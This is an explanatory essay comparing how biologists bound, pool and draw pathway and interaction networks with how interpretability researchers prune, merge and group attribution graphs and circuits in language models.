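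Mubeen and colleagues used such matches to build MPath, a merged database that combines equivalent pathways into one. They found that its enrichment results were more consistent and biologically plausible, and that it improved predictions in some cases. The improved predictions are better evidence than the plausibility, because researchers judge plausibility partly by what they already expect. They recommend using either several databases or a merged one.

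Merging pathways from different databases still involves choosing a border. A merged pathway that includes every gene listed in any of the databases has the widest border available, which hides effects limited to a few genes. The databases also divide up the cell differently below the level of pathways. *PathSys*, a 2006 paper on combining them, notes that KEGG built its records around relations between pairs of objects. BioCyc treated each state of a molecule and each reaction as a separate object. A program that merges the two has to adopt one scheme or invent another.

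The three databases also leave out a lot of what biologists draw. Agrawal and colleagues describe a program that reads the text in published pathway figures. It found 18,383 different human genes in 71,423 figures, far more genes than KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways had combined. A gene's name in a figure is weak evidence that it belongs to a pathway, but the count shows that many authors have set pathway boundaries where no database curator has.

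### Borders fitted to a purpose

Kondratova, Sompairac and colleagues (2018), in *Signalling maps in cancer research*, accept that borders between processes are fuzzy and that the same molecules take part in several. They recommend limiting each map to one biological function and deciding its purpose before drawing it. Their own DNA repair map was meant to explain how cells coordinate repair with cell division. Working with specialists, they included ten repair mechanisms, the four phases of the cell cycle, and the checkpoints at which a damaged cell stops dividing. Reactome has seven subpathways under DNA Repair and puts the cell cycle in a separate superpathway.

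Someone who wants to know why a damaged cell stops dividing needs the wider map, while someone studying a single repair enzyme would find most of it distracting. The right border depends on the map's purpose. A reader can check whether a particular map leaves out anything its stated purpose requires.

This defence works well for a person reading one map, but less well for enrichment analysis, where a program may test a list against thousands of pathways, each drawn for a different purpose, and rank them all in one table.

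### Pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph has three boundaries: the prompt, the output the researcher wants to explain, and the pruning threshold, which determines how many nodes remain. Without pruning, nearly everything active would be in the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features at each token position.

To count indirect influence as well as direct, the pruning program first takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scales these numbers so that all the edges into a node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of scaled edges, then *A*² gives the influence along paths of two steps, *A*³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

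*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. The program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output tokens, then keeps the highest-ranked nodes until their combined share of that influence reaches the threshold.

For example, suppose seven nodes have 30%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 5% of the influence. A threshold of 0.4 keeps two nodes, which together have 50%. A threshold of 0.7 keeps four, with 77%.

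Patel and colleagues computed graphs that had about 40 to 80 features for questions about capital cities, at a threshold of 0.4, and about 585 for 15 varied prompts, at a threshold of 0.7. Because the prompts differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, but it gives an idea of how much the size of a "circuit" can vary. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The reduced graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

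This is a clearer border than most pathway maps have, because anyone with the same graph and threshold will get the same nodes. The program ranks the nodes once, so the set it keeps at 0.4 is contained in the set it keeps at 0.7, much as Nucleotide Excision Repair is contained in DNA Repair. Researchers could publish both sets and show which of their conclusions need the larger one.

A threshold can still exclude something important if the method measures its influence badly. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affects the answer by changing where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. If so, the method underestimates the word's influence, and a strict threshold would remove it from the circuit.

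A related problem appears in the three capital-city questions on which Patel and colleagues' automatic method missed the intermediate state or country. In two cases, the pruned graph contained features for the state or country, but the method failed to identify them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features. The model might have skipped the intermediate step, or the features might have fallen below the pruning threshold. Pruning the same graph less strictly would be an easy way to find out.

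The choice of output can matter just as much. Patel and colleagues also studied the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". The graph had groups of features for several award categories, including documentaries. The documentary features compete with "Animated", so they perhaps don't belong in a circuit that explains why the model wrote that word, but they plainly belong in one that explains how it chooses among categories. Deciding whether to include them is the same kind of decision as whether to put the cell cycle on a map of DNA repair.

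### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with the prompt, output and threshold fixed, more than one circuit may pass the tests that researchers use. Suppose a network has two routes to an answer, and either is enough to produce it. A researcher who removes everything except one route will find that the network still produces the answer, and may conclude that this route is the circuit. Another researcher could run an equally good experiment on the other route and conclude that it is the circuit instead.

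Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and kept them small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because different algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm fitted different parts of it. No one can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how common the problem is there.

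A related experiment shows that a network's correct answers reveal little about how it reached them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva built each procedure into a hundred networks with different weights and structures, and all 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time.

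The researchers compared the networks' internal activity to tell the procedures apart. They used a measure called "congruity", which is high when two models are about as similar to each other as each is to altered versions of itself. Different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with procedures for finding duplicates.

Sun and Toneva also tried the measure on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using incomplete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit for the task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. According to Sun and Toneva, one of those studies also found that larger models used more components to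 carry out the same procedure. Two circuits of different sizes may therefore represent the same mechanism, just as a ten-step map and a twelve-step map can both represent the citric acid cycle.

However, congruity can't settle where a circuit's border should be. Sun and Toneva made the altered versions of a language model by changing the parts that earlier researchers had placed outside the circuit. If those researchers left out a part that matters, some of the altered versions no longer work in the same way as the original. A more direct approach is to look for an experiment that would give different results depending on which of two candidate circuits is correct. In the case of the two routes, a researcher could block one and leave everything else in place. If the model still gives the same answer, the blocked route can't be the whole circuit.

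## Networks pooled from many contexts and networks for one

Biologists rarely work out all the arrows on a pathway map in the same kind of cell. The evidence for one arrow may come from human proteins put into yeast, and the evidence for the next from mice. A curator who combines these results on one map makes a pooled network, and perhaps no cell contains everything on it. Wong, Krishnan and Troyanskaya (2018), in *GIANT 2.0*, make this point about Reactome and about BioGRID, a large database of interactions between genes and proteins. Neither database shows how a gene's role differs between tissues.

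A context-specific network contains only the interactions present in one cell type or condition. An attribution graph is context-specific in the same sense because it covers one prompt.

### A path that no cell contains

Suppose protein A activates protein B in the liver but not in neurons, perhaps because neurons lack a protein that brings A and B together. Suppose also that B activates protein C in neurons but not in the liver.

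| | A → B | B → C | Path from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Yes | No | No |
| Neurons | No | Yes | No |
| Pooled map | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both arrows on the pooled map are correct, and a curator could cite a good experiment for each. But a drug that blocks A doesn't reduce the activity of C in either tissue, although a reader of the map would expect it to. In the liver the drug affects B but not C, and in neurons it doesn't affect B.

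Recording how common each arrow is wouldn't solve the problem. Each arrow here holds in half of the tissues, but that would also be true if both held in the liver and neither in neurons, and then the path would exist in the liver. If a path has *k* arrows and each holds in a fraction *p* of cell types, the whole path exists in at least 1 − *k*(1 − *p*) of them. The one-line map of the ERK chain has eight arrows. If each held in 90% of cell types, at least 20% would have the whole chain. If each held in 85%, the formula gives a negative number, so there might be none. The map therefore has to record which cell types each arrow comes from, not just how many.

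### Networks for one tissue

The simplest way to make a tissue-specific network is to filter a pooled one by expression, which is how much RNA or protein the tissue makes from each gene. An interaction stays only if both of its proteins are present. *Construction and Analyses of Human Large-Scale Tissue Specific Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) combined protein measurements with a large interaction network in this way to make networks for 30 human tissues and cell types. Tissues with similar functions tended to share more interactions.

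A filter removes the false path only if one of the proteins is missing. If liver cells and neurons both contain A, B and C, the filter keeps both arrows in both tissues. The false path then appears on two maps, each labelled tissue-specific, which is arguably worse than one pooled map containing it.

Another approach is to predict which genes work together in a tissue. *Understanding multicellular function and disease with human tissue-specific networks* (Greene, Krishnan and colleagues, 2015) did this for 144 tissues and cell types by combining thousands of experiments. GIANT 2.0 covers 283, using data from more than 61,400 experiments. Each edge gives the probability that two genes are functionally related in that tissue. Genes can be related in this sense without their proteins touching or one acting on the other. The HumanBase site distributes such networks in full, with a probability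 for every pair of genes, and in a filtered version with only the best-supported edges.

HumanBase's networks start from a 10% probability that any two genes work together, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment's result is six times as likely for genes that work together in the liver as for genes that don't. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second, independent result that is three times as likely for genes that work together raises the odds to 18 to 9, a probability of 67%.

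The networks are tissue-specific predictions from pooled data. Many of the tissues are difficult or impossible to test directly, so much of the evidence presumably comes from other tissues. Wong and colleagues illustrate the networks with PARK7, a gene linked to inherited Parkinson's disease. In the brain network, its partners include an unusually large number of Parkinson's genes, while in skeletal muscle they include many genes that respond to male sex hormones. Biologists already knew of both roles, so the example shows only that the networks are plausible. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment, which confirmed the network's predictions about how blood vessels respond to an inflammatory signal.

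Differential networks show only what changes between two conditions. An interaction with a strength of 0.9 in both healthy tissue and a tumour doesn't appear, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 does. This helps identify what has gone wrong in the tumour. But the unchanged steps that connect the changed ones are missing, so the result can't serve as a map of how the tumour works. The differences are also less certain than the original measurements. If each strength has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.14.

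### Metabolic models for one cell type

A genome-scale metabolic model aims to include every reaction that an organism's genes make possible. *Context-Specific Metabolic Networks Are Consistent with Experiments* (Becker and Palsson, 2008) points out that many of these reactions are inactive in any particular cell type. Its algorithm, GIMME, starts with expression data and a task the cell is assumed to perform, such as growing. It looks for a way to perform the task that relies as little as possible on reactions whose genes have low expression. Unlike a simple filter, it can keep such a reaction if the task requires it. Other algorithms start with a core of well-supported reactions and remove other reactions as long as the core still works.

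Opdam, Richelle and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Methods for Tailoring Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, compared six algorithms on four human cancer cell lines. They started with Recon 1, a model of human metabolism, and tried four thresholds for counting a gene as active and three sets of limits on what the cells could take up or release. These combinations gave 288 models with a growth requirement. Five of the algorithms could also run without one, which gave another 240.

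The models ranged from fewer than 600 reactions to more than 1,800. Within each cell line, the expression threshold had the largest effect on which reactions a model contained. Two researchers who chose different thresholds could therefore publish very different networks from the same measurements.

Opdam and colleagues tested the models against experiments in which biologists had disabled genes one at a time and recorded which losses slowed the cells' growth. They deleted each gene from each of the 288 models and checked whether the model still predicted growth. Almost all the extracted models predicted the essential genes better than the full model did. The choice of algorithm explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy, more than the threshold or the limits on uptake did.

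Some of this improvement may come from the models being smaller. Opdam and colleagues measured accuracy by the *p*-value of a test on the genes a model predicted to be essential. A smaller network has fewer alternative routes, so more of its genes are essential, and a test on more genes tends to give a lower *p*-value even if the predictions are no better.

They also checked whether the 240 models without a growth requirement could perform 56 functions that cancer cells need, such as making particular molecules. Most performed more of them than models of the same size built from scrambled data. But 61% couldn't make phosphatidylinositol, a molecule that feeds a signalling pathway often overactive in tumours. The algorithms often kept the reactions that convert its forms into one another, because the enzymes for those reactions have high expression. These reactions form a cycle that can run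 in the model without any outside supply, and many models had lost the reactions that supply it. A map of such a model would show phosphatidylinositol with arrows in and out, but no way for the cell to get any.

Many models also did not use the amino acid tryptophan, although some cancers use it to evade the immune system. One reason was a gap in Recon 1, which linked a key reaction to only one of the three enzymes that can catalyse it. The other two are highly expressed in some cancers. Without links to them, the algorithms had little basis for keeping the reaction.

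Stricter thresholds gave better predictions of essential genes but removed more of the known functions. Opdam and colleagues recommend specifying a cell's known functions in advance. This is sensible, but part of a context-specific model then comes from what biologists already believed about the cell.

### Thin data and the case for pooling

A context-specific network can also lack a real interaction because there were too few measurements to detect it. Pierson, Koller and colleagues (2015), in *Sharing and Specificity of Co-expression Networks across 35 Human Tissues*, looked for genes whose activity rises and falls together across samples, but they had few samples for most of their tissues. With 100 samples, a correlation has to be above about 0.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 16 samples it has to be above about 0.5. If two genes had a true correlation of 0.3 in two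 tissues, one with 100 samples and one with 16, a researcher would probably detect it only in the tissue with 100, and the interaction would look specific to that tissue. In practice, the correlations have to be even stronger because researchers test a huge number of gene pairs.

Pooling reduces this problem by combining the available evidence. An interaction that several laboratories have found in different cell types is also less likely to be an error of one method. A pooled network also gives researchers a common reference for comparing tissues. GIANT 2.0 puts genes that two tissues share in the same positions on both maps, so readers can see which connections differ.

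Methods that extract a network for one context need a pooled network to start from, so biologists need both kinds. It is probably best to keep the pooled network and record, for each interaction, the contexts in which it has been found and the tissues in which somebody looked for it and didn't find it.

### Global weights and interference

The toy error can't happen in a single attribution graph, because every node and edge comes from the same run of the model. But the graph may not apply to another prompt, because the error terms that make the replacement model match the original are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

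One prompt can also give a misleading idea of what a feature does. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. From that prompt alone, it could be a detector for "is". On other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and all these words came shortly before "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that the feature promotes the word "capital".

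Ameisen and colleagues looked for "global weights", which would describe how features interact on every prompt. They considered only the influence that passes directly through the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. As in an attribution graph, this influence equals the source feature's activation times a virtual weight. Here, though, the virtual weight, *V*(s→t), leaves out attention, so it is the same on every prompt.

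Many of these weights are interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and nearly every feature has some weight to every later one. A weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, in which case it has no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

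They reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together. Their measure, called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), is

TWERA(s→t) = *V*(s→t) × E[*a*(s) × *a*(t)] / E[*a*(t)]

Here *a* is a feature's activation and E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, their TWERA is 0. If another pair has a virtual weight of 0.5 and the fraction is 4, its TWERA is 2. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when they were ranked by TWERA.

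TWERA can also miss real connections. If a source always turns its target off completely, the two are never active together, so TWERA is 0 despite the inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues say it handles inhibition badly. They also found that some extremely small virtual weights had a large TWERA, so the measure does more than remove interference.

They had more success when they kept only the features active on a narrow set of prompts. For addition, they used all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This is much like filtering a molecular network by expression, and it has the same weakness, because two features can each be active on ten problems without ever being active on the same one.

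It is hard to know how well any of these methods removes interference, because nobody has a list of the true connections in a real model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a toy model built to contain interference. It ranks the virtual weights by several methods, sets the low-ranked ones to zero and measures the model's error. With the best ranking, the reduced model made smaller errors than the complete one, which supports the idea that much of what was removed was noise, at least in the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that some methods for splitting a model's weights into components have not yet been tested on known interference.

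### Merging graphs from many prompts

The toy error can recur when researchers combine prompts. Suppose features A and B are active together in legal documents, and B and C are active together in recipes. If the virtual weights are positive, TWERA gives positive values to A → B and B → C, and the global graph shows a path from A to C that the model never uses. TWERA can remove a false arrow, but it is computed for only two features at a time, so it can't detect that a path is false if each arrow in it is real.

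Consensus circuits have a similar problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then kept the parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits. They did this for six tasks and five models, using two attribution methods. By the formula for pathway maps, three neurons are certain to appear together in at least one circuit only if each appears in more than two-thirds of the circuits, so a threshold of one half doesn't guarantee it.

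| Parts of the circuit | Median share of an example's circuit that the consensus covers | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% or 78.4%, depending on the method | No |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% or 4.5% | Yes |

Circuits made of the larger parts are stable, but disabling one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as disabling their own circuits did. Circuits made of neurons matter mainly for their own task but include very little of what happens on any one example. Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits made of features aren't both stable and task-specific either. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that attribution graphs for a concept share a stable core of features across prompts.

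The choice of method also made a large difference, as it did for Opdam and colleagues. The two methods' circuits of larger parts for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks: addition and remembering which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how well it preserved the full model's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a baseline with the circuit disabled.

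| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it wasn't a single mechanism. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both. The pooled map of A, B and C would also pass this kind of test. It correctly predicts that A affects B in the liver and that B affects C in neurons, but neither result shows that the full path from A to C is false. Rai and colleagues didn't search for individual false paths, but a reader could easily trace one from an addition edge, through a shared part, to a box edge.

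The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as the same question with different grammar or more names. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on both variants, and in 7 neither did. They suggest grouping examples with similar attribution patterns before looking for circuits, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

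Merging can also hide real connections. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating models, adds up a feature's effects at different positions, so effects of +3 at one position and −3 at another sum to 0. The method builds the detailed graph before merging positions because it might otherwise miss such a feature.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) is closer to a differential network. It scores features by how much they change when a fact is edited, and combines the scores over several phrasings. One formula favours features that recur, and another favours features that change strongly on any one phrasing. For example, one feature might score 2 on each of two phrasings, while another scores 4 and 0. The first formula gives them 2 and 1, but the second gives them 2 and about 2.8, which reverses their ranking. The method also discards any feature that rises on one phrasing and falls on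 another. This removes noise, but would also remove a feature whose role depends on the wording.

Pruning creates another kind of missing data. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a pruned feature as unobserved and compares the roles of two features only on prompts where both survived pruning. But if the two never survive on the same prompt, it sets their similarity to 0, the same value it gives features with nothing in common.

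Researchers can rerun a model on any prompt, so a merged neural-network graph is easier to check than a pooled biological map. If each edge lists the prompts it came from, software can search for a single prompt whose graph contains every edge in a path. If there is none, researchers can relax the pruning, in case it removed a weak edge, or try new prompts. Until they find such a prompt, they should draw the path as separate pieces.

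## Why very large maps are hard to understand

Combining results from many tissues or many prompts makes a network larger, and past a certain size its drawing becomes what biologists call a hairball. They use this word for three different complaints. Some mean that the drawing is unreadable because its lines cover one another and the labels. Others mean that the network has too many connections to remember, however clearly it is drawn. Others mean that the network would explain little even to someone who had memorised all of it.

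These complaints need different remedies. Printing the network on a wall might make every line legible, but it wouldn't make the lines easier to remember. Even a biologist who remembered every connection might not be able to explain why a damaged cell stops dividing.

### Sizes of some well-known maps

The cell-cycle part of Kohn's map is small by later standards. In 2005, Oda and colleagues published a somewhat larger map of signalling from the EGF receptor. *Comprehensive Map of the Regulated Cell Death Signaling Network* (Ravel, Monraz Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes a map of all the known ways cells actively bring about their own death. *Atlas of Cancer Signalling Network* (Kuperstein, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) maps processes that often go wrong in cancer, such as DNA repair and cell division. An interactome, the full set of physical interactions between an organism's proteins,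 is larger than any of these.

| Map | Molecules | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-cycle part of Kohn's map | 115 molecules | 203 interactions |
| Oda's EGF receptor map | Just over 300 molecular species | About 200 reactions |
| Regulated cell death map | 1,008 proteins | 2,020 reactions |
| Atlas of Cancer Signalling Network | 2,371 proteins | 4,826 reactions |
| A whole interactome | Over 10,000 proteins | Tens of thousands of interactions or more |

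The rows count different things. The cancer atlas, for example, has 5,975 chemical species because many of its proteins appear in several states or complexes. Still, the sizes vary so much that advice for a map the size of Kohn's may be useless for an interactome.

### When the lines cover the page

An interactome of 10,000 proteins with ten partners each would have 50,000 interactions, since each interaction involves two proteins. If each interaction is drawn as a line one pixel wide and 1,000 pixels long, about a quarter of the width of a 4K screen, the lines need 50 million pixels. The screen has about 8.3 million, a sixth as many. Zooming in separates the lines, but most of them then extend past the edge of the screen.

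Smaller networks can be unreadable too. *On Biological Network Visualization* (Gopal, 2017), a dissertation on what Gopal calls "the hairball problem", includes one researcher's comment that size was not really the trouble. The researcher said that even a network with only a few key nodes would look like "spaghetti" if all of them were connected, and also complained about nodes that belong to several groups at once, which no simple layout can show.

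More precise notation can add to the clutter. Some reactions need two starting molecules, but most network software allows a line to join only two nodes. The usual workaround is to add a node where the lines from both molecules meet. This makes the network larger, and a reader still can't tell whether the reaction needs both molecules or either one.

The complaint about memory also came up in Gopal's interviews. One researcher said biologists carry a "vast sea" of information in their heads and compare each pattern on the screen with it. They might be surprised to notice, for example, that one protein controls two genes with unrelated functions. The software can draw those links but has no record of which ones would surprise a biologist. A reader of a large network therefore has to remember the relevant biology, which the drawing doesn't supply, as well as the drawing itself.

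### Lander on knowledge and understanding

Lander (2010), in *The edges of understanding*, calls the hairball the icon of systems biology, as the double helix was of molecular biology. He describes diagrams whose edges are "so numerous as to strain the resolution of monitors and printers", but he is more concerned with the research behind them. He thinks that collecting ever more data about genes and proteins, which adds nodes and edges, is what molecular biologists have always done, only faster.

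Lander then imagines a different hairball, in which the nodes are whole bodies of knowledge and the edges are connections between them. He calls making these connections understanding. For instance, knowledge of the cell cycle connects to knowledge of daily sleep rhythms because both involve processes that repeat by themselves but respond to outside signals. A zebra's stripes fit too, if one thinks of them as a pattern that repeats in space instead of time.

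Lander's simplest example is splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of a fresh RNA copy and joins the rest. If shutting down any one of a set of genes stops splicing, and the proteins from these genes come together in one large complex, biologists readily conclude that the complex is a splicing machine. That idea leaves out most of the data, and Lander thinks it helps for that reason. He expects that scientists would need such simple models more than ever even if they had tested every imaginable hypothesis.

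A reader replied in *Genome hairballs and cartoon biology* (2010) that biologists lacked software for zooming into a hairball, seeing the details of its nodes and edges, and bringing all the available information together, which would be the ultimate "understanding" machine. But better software could make every line readable and save people from memorising it without producing the idea of a splicing machine.

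Lander identifies understanding partly by how satisfying a connection is, but a satisfying connection can be wrong. He also argues that models are valuable because they are useful and that trying to validate them is misguided. That is reasonable for a model like Newton's laws, which people knowingly use as an approximation. It is less reassuring when someone has just given a neat name to a tangle of lines, because the name may be the only reason the tangle seems to make sense.

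### What studies of readers have found

Gopal interviewed 21 researchers from nine organisations who had worked with and visualised biological networks. Their experience ranged from under five years to 25. Three people coded the interviews by theme, and the difficulties fell into three groups: data and its analysis, drawing and interpreting networks, and the limits of models. Some researchers couldn't tell in advance whether drawing their data as a network would reveal anything. One said that people end up focusing on a very small part of a network, because they can draw and colour that by hand.

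These reports describe frustration but don't measure what people understood. Gopal found the researchers through referrals from other researchers, so they may be more likely than biologists in general to know and agree with one another.

Gopal also collected 96 published figures of pathways and networks and assessed whether a reader could use them to complete each of ten tasks, such as finding clusters. This depended on the size and density of the network and on visual choices like colour. The assessment identifies figures that make a task impossible, but it doesn't measure how often a biologist would get the right answer from the others.

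In a later experiment, participants scanned networks whose nodes and edges varied in properties such as hue. Gopal used the results to estimate how each property helps or hinders scanning. These estimates could help a designer make important nodes stand out, but spotting a node is only a small part of working out what a network does.

When Gopal began, there was little evidence about how well people understand network drawings. A literature search in autumn 2014 found no studies of what users of biological network drawings need. Usability studies of standard layouts mostly tested rules for attractive drawing on graphs with only a few nodes. Gopal cites one result for larger networks, of 20 to 100 nodes. For several tasks, people may work more efficiently with a matrix (a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two are connected) than with a drawing. The exception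 was following a path, which biologists often use pathway maps to do.

### Modules and zoom levels

Kuperstein and colleagues call the richness of their cancer atlas a "double-edged sword" because its density makes it hard to navigate. They divide the atlas into five maps, and the maps into 52 modules. If each reaction belonged to only one module, the modules would average about 93 reactions, fewer than half the number of interactions in the cell-cycle part of Kohn's map.

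Dividing the atlas into modules brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve. Its makers objected that most databases split biology into disconnected pathways, while cancer affects many processes and the links between them. They found that the atlas had almost three times as many reactions per protein as Reactome, and that nearly all its reactions formed one connected network. A reader who opens one module sees a readable diagram but loses most of the links that make the atlas unusual.

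Many molecules in the cell-death map belong to more than one module. After a signal called TNF binds its receptor, the protein RIPK1 can help the cell survive or help kill it in one of two ways, depending on which other proteins are present. Reactive oxygen species, which are damaging by-products of oxygen use, start some kinds of cell death and carry out others. Ravel and colleagues tagged each molecule with the modules it belongs to. The tags show readers where else a molecule appears, but readers still have to combine the separate diagrams in their heads.

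Both maps also have semantic zoom, which changes the content of the map as well as its magnification. The top level shows only the core processes, and more reactions appear as the reader zooms in. In the cancer atlas, the core processes correspond to pathways already standard in the field, while the most detailed level comes from recent papers, so zooming out probably removes the newest findings first. Ravel and colleagues also drew a separate summary of the cell-death map that has only activation and inhibition arrows, much like an Activity Flow map.

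### Hive plots and BioFabric

Software usually arranges a network with a force-directed layout, in which the edges act like springs and the nodes push each other apart. Gopal cites a survey that found 19 published versions of this method. Different versions can draw the same network quite differently, so a reader can't safely infer much from a node's position.

A hive plot places the nodes by rule instead. The designer chooses a few straight axes that radiate from a centre and assigns each node to one, perhaps with transcription factors on one axis and kinases on another. A number, such as how many connections the node has, determines its distance from the centre. The edges curve between the axes. Readers can compare two networks drawn by the same rules, because differences between the pictures reflect differences in the data. But nodes that work closely together may be far apart, and the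 edges can still tangle in a dense network.

BioFabric draws each node as a horizontal line and each edge as a vertical line between two of them. Every edge has its own column, so no two edges overlap, but the drawing becomes very wide. At one pixel per column, the interactome of 50,000 interactions would span thirteen 4K screens side by side. Paths are also harder to follow than they are with arrows, because each step takes the reader along a row, down a column and along another row.

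Edge bundling merges lines that run in similar directions. The drawing then shows how strongly two regions of the network are connected, but readers often can't tell which nodes each line in a bundle connects.

All of these methods mainly make the drawing easier to read. A BioFabric plot of an interactome has as many connections to remember as a hairball of the same interactome, and it explains no more about the cell.

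### Filters and queries

A filter reduces both the clutter and the amount to remember by leaving things out. In the cancer atlas, a reader can highlight one molecule and its neighbours, then the neighbours of those, and so on. This works well for a step or two. If each molecule has ten partners, up to 100 others lie within two steps and up to 910 within three, so the view soon becomes a hairball again. A filter can also remove weak or poorly supported links, so a blank space on the map may also mean that a link was filtered out.

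With a query, a biologist can find out which proteins phosphorylate ERK without looking at most of the map. The answer is a short list, which needs no layout and little memory. But people find only what they thought to ask about. One researcher described biologists noticing that a protein had two unrelated targets, which a query would probably have missed.

Queries also depend on names. *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles* traces notes on Kohn's map back to the papers he cited. A protein called pRb on the map is RB in one of those papers, and "RB" can also stand for respiratory bronchiolitis, Rio Bravo virus or the element rubidium. On a well-annotated map, someone has already worked out what each name refers to.

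### A map as a reference work

Supporters of very large maps can answer much of the criticism by saying that people are meant to look things up in them, as in a dictionary, rather than read them from end to end. A map with an index, links to evidence and a search box can be useful in this way even if the whole map looks like a tangle of lines.

The work on Kohn's map shows how much effort such a reference can save. An annotator with a biomedical background read the cited papers several times and found 2,004 passages relevant to 76 of the map's notes, spread across 78 papers. But a citation doesn't always make a claim easy to check. One sentence in the note on interaction M4 says that two proteins' effects are not additive, which suggests that they act at the same site. No single passage in the cited paper supported the whole sentence.

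A reference work should be judged on how easily readers can find what they need and on whether it is accurate, complete and current. The cancer atlas draws on 2,919 articles, and its most detailed level includes only interactions supported by at least two independent studies. It covers 87 of the 138 genes on one list of cancer drivers, but only 150 of the 488 on a more exploratory list.

This defence answers the complaints about reading and memory, but it means accepting Lander's, since a reference work isn't meant to explain anything. It also doesn't apply to a hairball published as a figure without readable labels, because nobody can look anything up in it.

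### Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph for one short prompt can be as large as these biological maps. Birardi and Paulo report that graphs for Gemma-2-2B routinely have 600 to 5,000 features. Their Dallas graph had 1,182 features at the pruning threshold they chose, which is more than the number of proteins on the cell-death map.

Interpretability researchers group features into supernodes, much as biologists group molecules into modules. But a module contains different molecules that work together, often one after another, while the features in a supernode have similar roles. A supernode is therefore closer to a box marked "RAF", which stands for several similar proteins. Combining similar features should lose less information than combining a chain of different steps, if the features really are similar.

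Supernodes also give readers less to remember by leaving out most features. A hand-annotated version of Gemma's Dallas graph has 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo calculated that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those features. The short explanation in the published figure may still be correct, but it leaves out most of the influence in the graph.

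Grouping features into supernodes by hand takes one to two hours per graph. At an hour and a half each, 1,000 graphs would take one person about nine months of full-time work. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the grouping, using three kinds of evidence about which features belong together: their connections, their responses to other prompts, and written descriptions of them.

### ADAG and attribution profiles

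Arora and colleagues group individual MLP neurons by their connections. For each neuron and prompt, their ADAG program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. These two lists are the neuron's attribution profile.

To compare two neurons, ADAG scores the similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, each from −1 to 1. It replaces negative scores with 0 and combines the two scores as a harmonic mean:

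similarity = 2 × *input* × *output* / (*input* + *output*)

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have a combined similarity of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that push the output in opposite directions have a combined similarity of 0. Neurons that respond to the same words can have opposite effects on the answer, and a box containing both would hide the conflict. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods.

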